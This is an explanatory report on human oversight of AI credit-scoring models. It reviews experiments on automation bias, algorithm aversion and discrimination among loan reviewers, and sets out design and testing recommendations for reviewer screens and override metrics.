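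Some recent experiments suggest that people reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. Such comparisons depend on how often the advice was correct, because an accurate system gives people more chances to reject correct advice. So if a lender's model is very accurate, most of its reviewers' mistakes will probably be needless overrides, unless they rarely override it.

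### Twelve pairs of applicants

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) studied prejudice and both kinds of misplaced reliance among 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers work for or with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

To get applicants whose behaviour they could measure, the researchers first had 528 members of the public play two games in February 2023. In the lending game, each player received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which a project turned into 300 points, and then chose how much to repay. Players could repay nothing, but on average they repaid 108 points. In the hiring game, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The researchers then trained AI models on the results. A "fair" model used age, education, income and a score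 from a motivation questionnaire, which stood in for an interview. A discriminatory model also used gender and nationality, and it gave men and Germans higher grades.

That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the discriminatory model's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on the result of one applicant they had chosen.

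Even when a model gave one of two applicants a much better grade, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. The table shows how the applicants they chose performed and how the applicants the models recommended would have performed.

| Average result | No AI | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
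|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by applicants whom lenders chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by applicants whom the model recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by applicants whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by applicants whom the model recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Having a model did not help the professionals, who did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random. Lenders who always followed the discriminatory model would have earned 10 points more on each loan of 100. That advantage may be inflated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

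*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter, peer-reviewed account, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Inattention or confusion would produce similar figures. Among professionals who decided alone, the applicants' characteristics and the professionals' own characteristics and stated preferences explain only about 4% of the variation in choices, so the professionals' judgements were not very firm even without the models' advice.

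#### What happened to discrimination

Without AI, a woman competing against a similar man had about a 54% chance of selection. Coming from the other country lowered an applicant's chance by about 3.5 percentage points. These effects are small, but a bank that repeated them across thousands of applicants would have a serious legal problem.

With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still chose Italians less often. With the discriminatory model, professionals chose fewer Italians than before, and male professionals began to favour male applicants. The peer-reviewed version reports that the group as a whole turned against women, while the detailed analysis in the full report describes mainly a loss of women's earlier advantage. The evidence for the effect on Italians is stronger.

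Human oversight did not prevent discrimination, although the professionals knew which model they were using. They even rated the two models as equally fair. How much people said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it, so a lender cannot find out how its reviewers use a model by asking them.

An accurate model could in theory help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more effectively. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this argument, which comes from the economist Khan, with an employer who hires a woman over a man only if she seems at least two points better. Suppose her work would score 7 and his would score 6. With an accurate prediction, the employer sees that she is only one point better and always hires the man. Without it, the employer may guess 8 for her and 5 for him, so she sometimes gets the job. If this had happened in the experiment, the professionals'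 stated preferences would have affected their choices more strongly when they had a model, but there was no consistent sign of that with either model.

#### What the professionals said

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, and they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may feel little guilt about following a biased algorithm, because responsibility seems to pass to the system.

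Several interviewees thought they were better than the AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together. The researchers suspect the AI was better at this. Liu's findings on Chinese loan officers support them, since the officers gave each variable a fixed weight while the model used combinations of variables. The explanations in the experiment may have encouraged the interviewees' belief by showing a separate grade for each characteristic. Interviewees also wanted to know how their past decisions had turned out and when they should override the model. Bank staff rarely get this feedback or guidance in their real work.

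#### What an online game leaves out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework for judges who use risk scores helps to show what the experiment can and cannot establish. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a model's prediction depends on hard information, X. A person's prediction depends on X, on soft information, U, and on noise, ε, such as fatigue or an applicant's manner:

model: Ŷ = f(X)

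person: Ŷ = g(X, U, ε)

In the experiment U was empty, because the professionals saw only facts that the model also had and could not ask the applicants anything. They could add little except noise and prejudice. In that respect the setup is more like American car lending than the interviews in Zhejiang.

The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, the professionals got no feedback between choices, and repaying a stranger in a game differs from repaying a bank that can report you to a credit bureau. The experiment is good evidence that experienced staff do not correct a discriminatory model just because someone tells them it discriminates, but it shows little about how often loan officers follow advice at work.

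### Lay lenders and microloan evaluators

In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk predicted risks for loan applicants and criminal defendants with the help of a model. They could not judge how accurate their own predictions or the model's were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

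In a 2021 experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 participants, some decided whether a government should grant loans, which meant weighing the risk of default against the good the money would do. Seeing a risk estimate made them more cautious, and they granted 8.3% less aid. Even a correct estimate of one consideration can therefore lead people to give less weight to the others. The same could happen to a loan officer who has a percentage for the risk of default and nothing comparable for the harm of a wrongful refusal. Participants in both experiments were members of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how professionals behave.

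Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, studied evaluators who approved real loans on a microlending platform, which makes very small loans. Using repeat applications to separate two sources of bias, they found that evaluators favoured women partly because they liked them as a group, whatever its members did (preference-based bias), and partly because they misjudged how well women repay (belief-based bias). The belief-based bias shrank as evaluators saw who repaid.

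In simulations that removed either bias, the platform treated men and women more equally and earned more, because it approved more men who would repay. Machine-learning models trained on the evaluators' decisions inherited the bias, though generally in a weaker form. Hu and colleagues suggest reducing the evaluators' bias and having them assess new applicants, while models assess repeat applicants.

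Feedback can correct a belief, but it seems less likely to remove a dislike. Selective labels also limit feedback, because evaluators who think badly of a group and refuse most of its members get little evidence that could change their minds. The bias in favour of women, which also appeared among the European professionals who had no AI, shows why it is risky to check only for the prejudice one expects.

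### Does a person with a model do better than the model?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. Most of the AI systems in it were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools results from 420 papers on generative AI. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' average results in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a g of +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

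| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | – |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | – |

The last two rows come from the discussion of the 2024 analysis in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and they fit the pattern in the lending studies. The first row offers little reassurance to a lender with a good model, because that lender's alternative to human review is to use the model alone.

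Results vary a lot around these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses in the 2024 analysis were in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content, and that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a comparison with AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. That analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it applies more to AI-written credit memos than to credit scores.

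Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports letting the model analyse the figures while the officer makes the phone call. However, the finding is exploratory, and the studies with divided tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

### From hospitals and courtrooms to banks

Much of the research on automation bias comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. Clinicians who misjudge 20 cases in 100 without advice would therefore misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. The figure comes from a few studies, in areas such as reading electrocardiograms and administering drugs.

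Results like this may overstate the problem among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Where experts did show the bias on familiar tasks, the evidence was much weaker. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. But loan officers paid by the number of approvals have a similar reason to hurry, so professional status alone is not much protection against the bias.

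Judges' decisions resemble loan officers' more closely than clinicians' do. Judges have recorded facts, a risk score and a person to question, and courts never learn whether a defendant they detained would have offended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when doing so helps. A bank could likewise buy an accurate model and see hardly any change in its decisions if its officers are free to disregard the model.

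Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that the lists recruiters made by hand were fairer on gender than those the AI made alone. More deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results. The AI was apparently more biased than the recruiters, whereas the microloan evaluators were more biased than the models trained on their decisions. Whether human review makes outcomes fairer depends on the particular model and staff, so a bank has to measure both.

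The causes of these failures probably carry over to finance better than their sizes do, because workload, false alarms and misplaced confidence affect anyone who supervises a system. But loan officers often get feedback more slowly than clinicians, so their bad habits are likely to last longer than experiments with quick feedback suggest.

### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad model?

Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the lending experiments above, drew on this evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what these policies ask, because they do not reliably spot errors and their overrides often make decisions worse. In his view, the requirement still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed systems they would otherwise have to justify, and it shifts blame for failures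 to frontline employees. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that its form of oversight works before putting the system to democratic review.

Defenders of human review reply that these failures happen when reviewers work in bad conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, distinguishes symbolic gestures from meaningful oversight, in which people take an active part and improve decisions. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises the conditions for effective oversight, which largely match those in the OCC's and the FSB's guidance. The defence is circular if "meaningful" only means that the review worked. Defenders have to name the conditions in advance, and then somebody has to check whether reviewers who have them do better.

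The lending evidence supports the reply on individual facts, since the suppliers' staff and the officers in Zhejiang did better when they had information the model lacked. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad to fit these results, although Green's evidence is strong for lay people and for reviewers who have no information of their own.

The evidence supports Green on flaws that affect a whole group. The professionals with the discriminatory model knew that it discriminated and had full authority to reject its advice. But their pay depended on how the chosen applicants performed, and they would have earned more by following the discriminatory model than the fair one. Incentives that help a reviewer find good borrowers can therefore work against fairness, and the interviewees' loyalty to their employers suggests that the same conflict exists in the workplace.

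Outside pressure may be needed to change that. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and Bogen (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in American fair-lending programmes, which test lenders' decisions for discrimination. They found that firms did this work mainly because of supervisors' examinations, and that its practical effect often depended on how firms weighed it against competing business incentives. This is closer to the institutional scrutiny Green wants than to review of individual files.

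Green's claim that human review legitimises bad systems has the least direct evidence, since none of these experiments measured whether firms adopted worse models because a person would check them. The mechanism is still plausible in finance, because under the OCC's risk tiers and the FSB's June advice on models that are hard to explain, a firm could get credit for a reviewer whose effectiveness nobody has tested. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* makes the related argument that without continuous and rigorous assessment, human oversight may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off.

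A bank can reasonably rely on a loan officer to discover that an applicant's employer is closing, provided the officer has time to call, but it should not rely on the same officer to guard against a model that underrates Italian applicants. The 477 professionals who knowingly worked with such a model chose fewer Italians than their colleagues who had no model.

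## Designing what the reviewer sees

An officer who has time to phone a customer still needs to know what to ask and what the answer would change, and both depend largely on what the screen shows. A screen that shows only "9%, approve" gives the officer nothing to compare the customer's answers with, while reading forty charts uses up the time for the call. Researchers have compared several designs in studies with working loan and fraud staff, and in one experiment reviewers made better decisions when they saw less information.

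### What reviewers told researchers

Human-centred design starts with the reviewers' work. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of German consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of them employees of lenders. Front-desk advisers described cases in which the system would not accept accurate data. In one, a man had taken a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension began, but the rating system treated him as having no income. Another banking expert pointed out that online forms have no free-text field where a customer could explain such circumstances.

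Staff also misunderstood the tool. Those who worked closely with it called it AI, but managers explained that it followed fixed rules. The difference matters to an officer holding the severance letter, because a model trained on many past loans might have learned from similar cases, while a rule that counts only salary will always miss the payment. Züger and colleagues suggest making one person responsible for overseeing the whole process and explaining it to everyone involved.

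Experience can mislead officers too. One adviser complained about credit staff who turn down a sound business because they once had a loan default in its sector. A screen could show the sector's actual default rate beside the file.

Employees of an insurer had similar misconceptions. In *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (2022), all but one of the staff interviewed thought the AI searched for keywords, when it used machine learning to classify text. Some added words to their writing that they believed would improve its predictions. All wanted explanations, though some said they would not have time to read one for every case.

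*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a screen for analysts who look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The first version showed a probability and a chart of how far each of ten variables had raised or lowered it. Analysts found the chart slow to read, and they had to know how the developers had defined each variable. The developers added a short summary by a language model, which might mention that incoming payments had jumped above the account's usual level. Analysts reported that they could then decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look.

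Their reports do not show that they made better decisions. The developers cite a study in which more than 90% of non-experts found such summaries convincing, but being convincing is a drawback when the estimate is wrong.

In *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), eight loan officers and nine data scientists each spent an hour with a prototype for checking whether a model treats groups fairly. They then rated statements about the prototype, such as whether the screen gave them the information they needed. These ratings can reveal a missing function, but they cannot show whether a loan officer would detect an unfair model.

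*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses workshops in which the people who would do the oversight help design the screen. It also aims for a job that motivates reviewers and leaves them some autonomy, which a screen with only a "confirm" button does not do.

A lender could turn these findings into requirements that it can check:

| What researchers found | Requirement | How to check it |
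|---|---|---|
| Unusual incomes did not fit the form | A free-text note that stays with the file | Does the risk analyst find the severance payment without calling the branch? |
| Staff misjudged what the system does | A line listing the data it used and left out | Can an officer name two things the estimate ignores? |
| Charts took too long to read | Main reasons in words, with the figures one click away | Can a new officer state the main reason within 30 seconds? |
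| Staff had no time for every explanation | Reasons open automatically only on referred cases | Do officers finish a file in the time the lender allows? |

### Reasons, or only a score

Two experiments with fraud analysts reached different conclusions about whether explanations help. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) used real online payments that a deployed model was unsure about. Analysts saw the payment data alone, the data with a risk score, or the data with a score and an explanation of it. With the score, they were faster but much less accurate than with the data alone. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy but took up some of the time saved.

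*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) found the same pattern in speed, but here the score made analysts more accurate, and adding explanations brought no further improvement. Its researchers warn that analysts may do worse when the share of fraud in a test differs from what they expect from their work. They also counted the cost of each mistake, since missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer cost very different amounts, and found that higher accuracy did not always mean lower losses.

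The evidence from lending favours showing reviewers the algorithm's reasons. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, varied whether loan evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale and whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant. Lu described the same experiment to ASU News, and the "encouragement" to evaluate recommendations critically consisted of showing the rationale. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, by amounts that varied across the four combinations.

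Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators overrode the algorithm, but their overrides became more accurate. They turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid, and they did not approve significantly more who defaulted. A lender that counted only overrides would have missed the improvement.

#### Reasons that contradict each other

The overrides that helped most came when evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons did not fit together. Suppose the software recommends refusal and lists three main factors: a steady income, five years without a late payment, and a recent change of address. Two of the three count in the applicant's favour. An officer who sees this list, and not just "13%, refuse", can notice the conflict without any private information and has a reason to open the file.

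Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that general differences in how evaluators and the algorithm judge applicants led to more disagreement but did not improve the result. Disagreeing with how a model weighs the factors is therefore a poor reason to override it. A better reason is that the explanation given does not support the recommendation.

Some contradictions are only apparent, because the model may be combining variables. For example, a high income may count against an applicant if it started last month and replaced a lower, steadier one. An officer who sees an odd list of reasons should check the documents before overriding the model's assessment.

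#### Reasons need a file to check them against

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only explanations. When they had both, fewer borrowers defaulted than under machine-only decisions, and the gap between men and women narrowed. *1 + 1 > 2?* attributes this to active rethinking, in which evaluators connected new details with facts they had overlooked.

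An explanation such as "short time in current job" is hard to question if the officer can see nothing else about the job. With the full file, the officer may notice that the applicant moved to a better-paid post at the same company. Each reason on the screen should therefore link to the document or data behind it. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so a test by another team would strengthen the case for this design.

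Lu and Zhang also suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and sending officers those whose features form no consistent pattern. A referral band based only on the risk estimate cannot distinguish between the two kinds of case. Suppose the average applicant has a 10% risk, and the software adds or subtracts points for each factor. One applicant's factors add 1 point and subtract 2, and another's add 12 and subtract 13. Both end up at 9%, but the second has strong evidence on both sides, and an officer is more likely to find that the software has misread some of it. A lender could refer such cases even when the estimate is outside the band, though neither experiment tested that rule.

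#### Telling the officer what would change the result

A counterfactual explanation states what would have led to a different decision, for example that the model would have approved the applicant if they had earned €300 more a month. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in a loan task. People who saw counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than people who saw no explanation. They also understood their explanation less well than people who saw how much each factor had counted towards the decision. Six participants nevertheless called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

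The main screen should show the factors that produced the risk estimate, because the officer has to decide whether the estimate is right for this applicant. Counterfactuals show applicants what to change before applying again, so they can go in the letter to the customer.

### A probability or a yes/no signal

A precise estimate seems better than a simple signal, because a reviewer can always work out the signal from the estimate. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors averaging 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each judged 50 simplified applications from Home Credit, an international lender. They earned $0.10 each time they approved an applicant who had repaid on time or refused one who had not.

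Each specialist worked under all five conditions in random order, with ten applications in each. In four of the conditions, the specialists saw output from a model trained on data from about 300,000 applicants. The model had all the information they had and more, and they could not question the applicants.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
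| The exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The yes/no signal at 50% beat the exact probability by 4 points and the application alone by 6. After Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between applications, its lead over the probability fell to about 3 points but remained statistically significant. Specialists took about 43 seconds per application with the signal, 7% less than with the probability. The exact probability was not significantly better than no AI.

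#### Why less information can help

Specialists gave their own impression of the application too much weight. This can happen when they count the same evidence twice. For example, the model has already used the applicant's income, so a specialist who adjusts the model's estimate out of concern about that income counts it again.

The effect is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. Suppose two thirds of all applicants repay, which is odds of 2. The model gives one applicant a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5. The specialist reads the same data and thinks the chance is 40%, or odds of 0.67. Since the specialist knows nothing extra, the best estimate is still 60%, and the right decision is to approve. A specialist who treats the two opinions as independent evidence will combine them like this:

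combined odds = model's odds × own odds / odds for the average applicant = 1.5 × 0.67 / 2 = 0.5

Odds of 0.5 mean a 33% chance of repayment, so the specialist refuses a loan that deserved approval.

Now suppose the screen shows only that the probability is above 50%, and that 80% of the applicants in that group repay, which is odds of 4. The same faulty calculation gives 4 × 0.67 / 2 = 1.33, or a 57% chance of repayment, and the specialist approves. Grouping the doubtful applicant with stronger ones makes the signal more favourable than this applicant deserves, which offsets the specialist's excessive pessimism. Grouping has the opposite effect for applicants just below 50%, whom a specialist might otherwise approve because of a good impression.

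If applicants with a 65% chance of repaying should get a loan, a 70% threshold is too high, because the resulting "no" pushes reviewers towards refusing them. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best threshold is approximately the point at which someone who had only the model's estimate would switch from refusing to approving. This holds if a small change in the threshold has little effect on which reviewers follow the signal, and if the cases in which they follow it resemble the rest.

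In the experiment, both kinds of mistake counted equally, so the point was 50%. For the lender in the first section, the point is a 90% chance of repayment, which is equivalent to its cut-off of 10% default risk.

Many lenders already use simple signals, including the German banks with their traffic lights. The American mortgage company Freddie Mac has a system that gives lenders a recommendation by category for each loan. The poor results at 30% and 70% suggest that colours help little if a lender sets their boundaries by intuition.

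#### Limits of the yes/no signal

Following the model at the 50% threshold would have produced 82% correct decisions, 8 percentage points more than the best group of specialists achieved. Approving everyone would have produced 66%. If reviewers have no information that the model lacks, a yes/no signal only reduces the harm they do. The signal makes sense when the law or the lender's policy requires a human reviewer.

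In the EU, such a design also carries a legal risk. If reviewers see a "yes" and usually follow it, that is strong evidence that the decision "draws strongly" on the score, which is the test in the SCHUFA ruling. The AI Act will also require providers to enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly, which is hard when the output is one word. A bank could show the signal first and let the officer open the probability and the reasons, although the experiment did not test that combination.

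Specialists' preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them most. At the end, 69 chose the probability, 45 a yes/no signal and 35 no AI help. About half of those who had earned most with one of the yes/no signals asked for the probability. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI help as women, although both did about equally well without it. Less experienced specialists also gained more than experienced ones.

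Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points. But two applicants with the same estimate could then get a "yes" with one officer and a "no" with another, which a lender would struggle to explain to them.

Unlike in normal lending, a third of the applicants in the experiment failed to repay on time, and a wrong approval cost no more than a wrong refusal. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite another experiment, in which members of the public checked facts no better with simplified AI estimates than with full ones.

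### Judging before or after the model

Some designers want reviewers to record their own decision before they see the model's estimate, so that they cannot copy it. Researchers often use this order. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants first judge a loan application alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again, which shows what the advice changed. A lender that used this order could also see what the advice changed, and later compare both decisions with whether the borrower repaid.

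The arguments against it are that officers have to spend time deciding twice on every file and may stubbornly defend their first answer. That would be harmful if, like the American specialists, they already give their own impression too much weight.

Dreyfuss and Hoong found that whether specialists saw the AI's output or the application first made no systematic difference to their decisions or final estimates. Asking specialists for an estimate before showing them the second piece of information had no systematic effect either. But the AI's output came first in only a random 10% of the cases with AI help, or about 600 decisions, too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points. The specialists also spent under a minute on each case, so the result may not hold for an officer who has spent half an hour with the applicant.

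An officer reviewing a case in a referral band cannot judge it fully blind, because the officer knows from the referral that the estimate is near the cut-off. The lender can hide only whether the estimate is above or below the cut-off.

For interviews, a useful compromise would be for the officer to record what the customer said before seeing the estimate, for instance that her employer is closing its office in June, and to record the decision afterwards. An officer who has already seen "9%, approve" may leave the remark out or describe it as a rumour. Writing down a fact also commits the officer to less than writing down "refuse". None of the experiments tested this order, but it adds little work, since the officer has to document the fact for any override anyway.

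### Slowing down on uncertain cases

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling uncertain model estimates. A lender can withhold the estimate and have the officer decide without it, or show it with a yellow flag as a reminder to take extra care. The paper is a legal analysis using a hypothetical credit model and doesn't measure how officers behave.

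Withholding an uncertain AI estimate helps only if reviewers judge such cases better without it, and the evidence often shows they don't. It also discards information, since even an uncertain estimate can improve a close decision.

#### Why uncertainty falls unevenly

Models tend to be less certain about groups that are poorly represented in past loans. If a lender withholds uncertain estimates, applicants from these groups wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The lender then has to show the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think this would be hard to show, because the lender could recalibrate the model or use flags instead.

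They consider flags easier to defend, since every applicant goes through the same process and the officer always sees the estimate. But an officer may read the flag as a warning about the applicant. Suppose a lender flags 10% of applicants with long credit histories and 40% of those with short ones, and each flag raises the chance of a needless refusal by 10 percentage points. The flags would then cause needless refusals for 1% of the first group and 4% of the second.

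Sargeant and colleagues doubt that overrides would make up for this. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues, which found that most overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups already better off. They apply this result to lenders, but it comes from judges' decisions on defendants awaiting trial. Unlike loan officers, judges may also be unable to phone an employer.

Extra attention can also be an advantage, which is why applicants with unusual credit records got a wider referral band. Review helps them if the officer uses the time to learn something, but it is a burden if it only delays the decision.

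#### What the flag should measure

Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. For a probability of default p, the formula is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the predicted default risk is 0% or 100%, and peaks at 1 when the risk is 50%. That suits a decision whose threshold is 50%, but most lenders refuse applicants at a much lower risk. If the example lender flagged cases with entropy above 0.9, the flags would go to applicants with a default risk between about 32% and 68%, all of whom it already refuses. The customer at 9%, whose case is a close call, has an entropy of only 0.44 and would get no flag.

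A flag based on distance from the cut-off doesn't help either once the lender has a referral band, because every case the officer sees would be flagged, and officers soon ignore a warning that is always there.

A more useful flag would mark estimates based on little information. Two applicants may both be rated at 9% risk, one from ten years of records and the other from only three months. The first estimate reflects the ordinary chance that a borrower runs into trouble, which further inquiry cannot remove. The second may change a lot once the officer sees older bank statements. The flag should include the reason and a suggested step, such as "only three months of records, ask for earlier statements", so that the officer does not mistake the flag for a sign of the applicant's bad character.

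#### Does friction improve decisions?

Designers call deliberate obstacles like these "friction". *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several additions to an AI's advice in an experiment outside finance. People were significantly more accurate when they saw how confident the AI was, but not when they were asked to assess themselves or when the AI asked them questions. This is weak evidence for lenders, but it suggests that a useful fact about the estimate can improve accuracy more than an additional step.

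Extra steps also take time from other cases, and a forced 30-second wait gives the officer no new facts if there is nothing to look up. Lu recommends highlighting signals that help people spot mismatches between the model's reasoning and the case. A lender could interrupt officers only when an estimate is based on little data or its reasons seem to contradict each other, and let them work through the rest at their own pace.

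### Screens for reviewers with and without extra information

The experiments seem to disagree. Exact probabilities were of little use to the American loan specialists, while evaluators in Asia did better when they saw more information. Evidence from hospitals may help explain the difference. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a case should usually go to either the AI or a person alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

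Some of what a loan officer knows is not in the model's data. The officer's impression of a payslip repeats information the model has already used, but a customer's remark that their office is closing adds something new. A good screen should therefore ask the officer only for new information. It can state that the estimate already includes income, rent and credit history, and provide a field for facts from outside the file. An officer who enters "income seems low" can then see that the model has already taken income into account.

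Officers who collect new facts also need the exact estimate. Suppose the cut-off is 10%, two applicants have estimated risks of 9% and 7.5%, and the officer learns something about each that adds two points. The officer should now refuse the first applicant, whose risk is 11%, but still approve the second, whose risk is 9.5%. With only a yes/no signal, the officer would see "yes" for both and could not tell which decision to change. The exact estimate matters less if every new fact moves the risk by four points, as in the earlier example, because that reverses any recommendation within the band.

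Reviewers who have no facts beyond the model's can still improve an assessment if they can see how the model misused those facts. Lu and Zhang's evaluators had extensive information and the machine's explanations, so they could look for such errors. The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment saw eight figures about each applicant and no explanation of the model's output, so they had little chance of finding any.

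| Part of the screen | Officer who interviews the applicant | Underwriter who sees only the model's data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Exact percentage, with the cut-off beside it | Above or below the cut-off, with the percentage on request |
| Reasons | Main factors, linked to documents, and a list of data the model did not use | Main factors, with conflicts between them highlighted |
| Order | New facts first, then the estimate | Either |
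| Extra time | When there is little data and the applicant can supply more | When the reasons conflict |
| If the reviewer finds nothing | Follow the model | Follow the model |

The officer's screen for the customer with the 9% estimate would open with her application, her contact details and a note that the bank has only a few months of her account history. It would suggest asking about her job, because the model's inputs include her employer's name but nothing about the employer's plans. Once the officer has recorded that the office is closing, the screen would show the 9% estimate, the 10% cut-off and the three main reasons for the estimate. The officer could then see that the estimate counts her current salary in her favour, even though the closure puts that salary in doubt.

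## Testing whether the review works

A good screen gives officers a better chance of noticing when the model is wrong, but a lender has to test them to find out whether they do. The easiest figures to collect are how often officers agree with the model and how often they override it, but neither shows whether they catch its errors. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. In its 2025 report on human oversight, the EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the police were judging for themselves.

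### Same override rate, different results

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Officer A overrides 70 recommendations, of which 30 were wrong and 40 were right. That leaves 20 missed errors and 40 new ones, so 94% of the final decisions are right, compared with 95% for the model alone. Officer B also overrides 70 recommendations, but 45 of those were wrong and only 25 were right, so 97% of the final decisions are right.

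| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | about 46 of 50 (93%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 40 of 950 (4.2%) | 25 of 950 (2.6%) | about 67 of 950 (7%) |
| Correct final decisions | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The two percentages in the middle rows are the ones to track. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Over-reliance should be calculated as a share of the cases in which the AI was wrong, and under-reliance as a share of those in which it was right. Officer A's 20 missed errors are only 2% of all cases, but they are 40% of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

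Good recommendations outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1 here, so overriding even a small share of the good ones can cancel out the benefit of catching many bad ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. Officer A's overrides are right 43% of the time, compared with 64% for Officer B's. In lending, the test should weight each override by the money it gains or loses.

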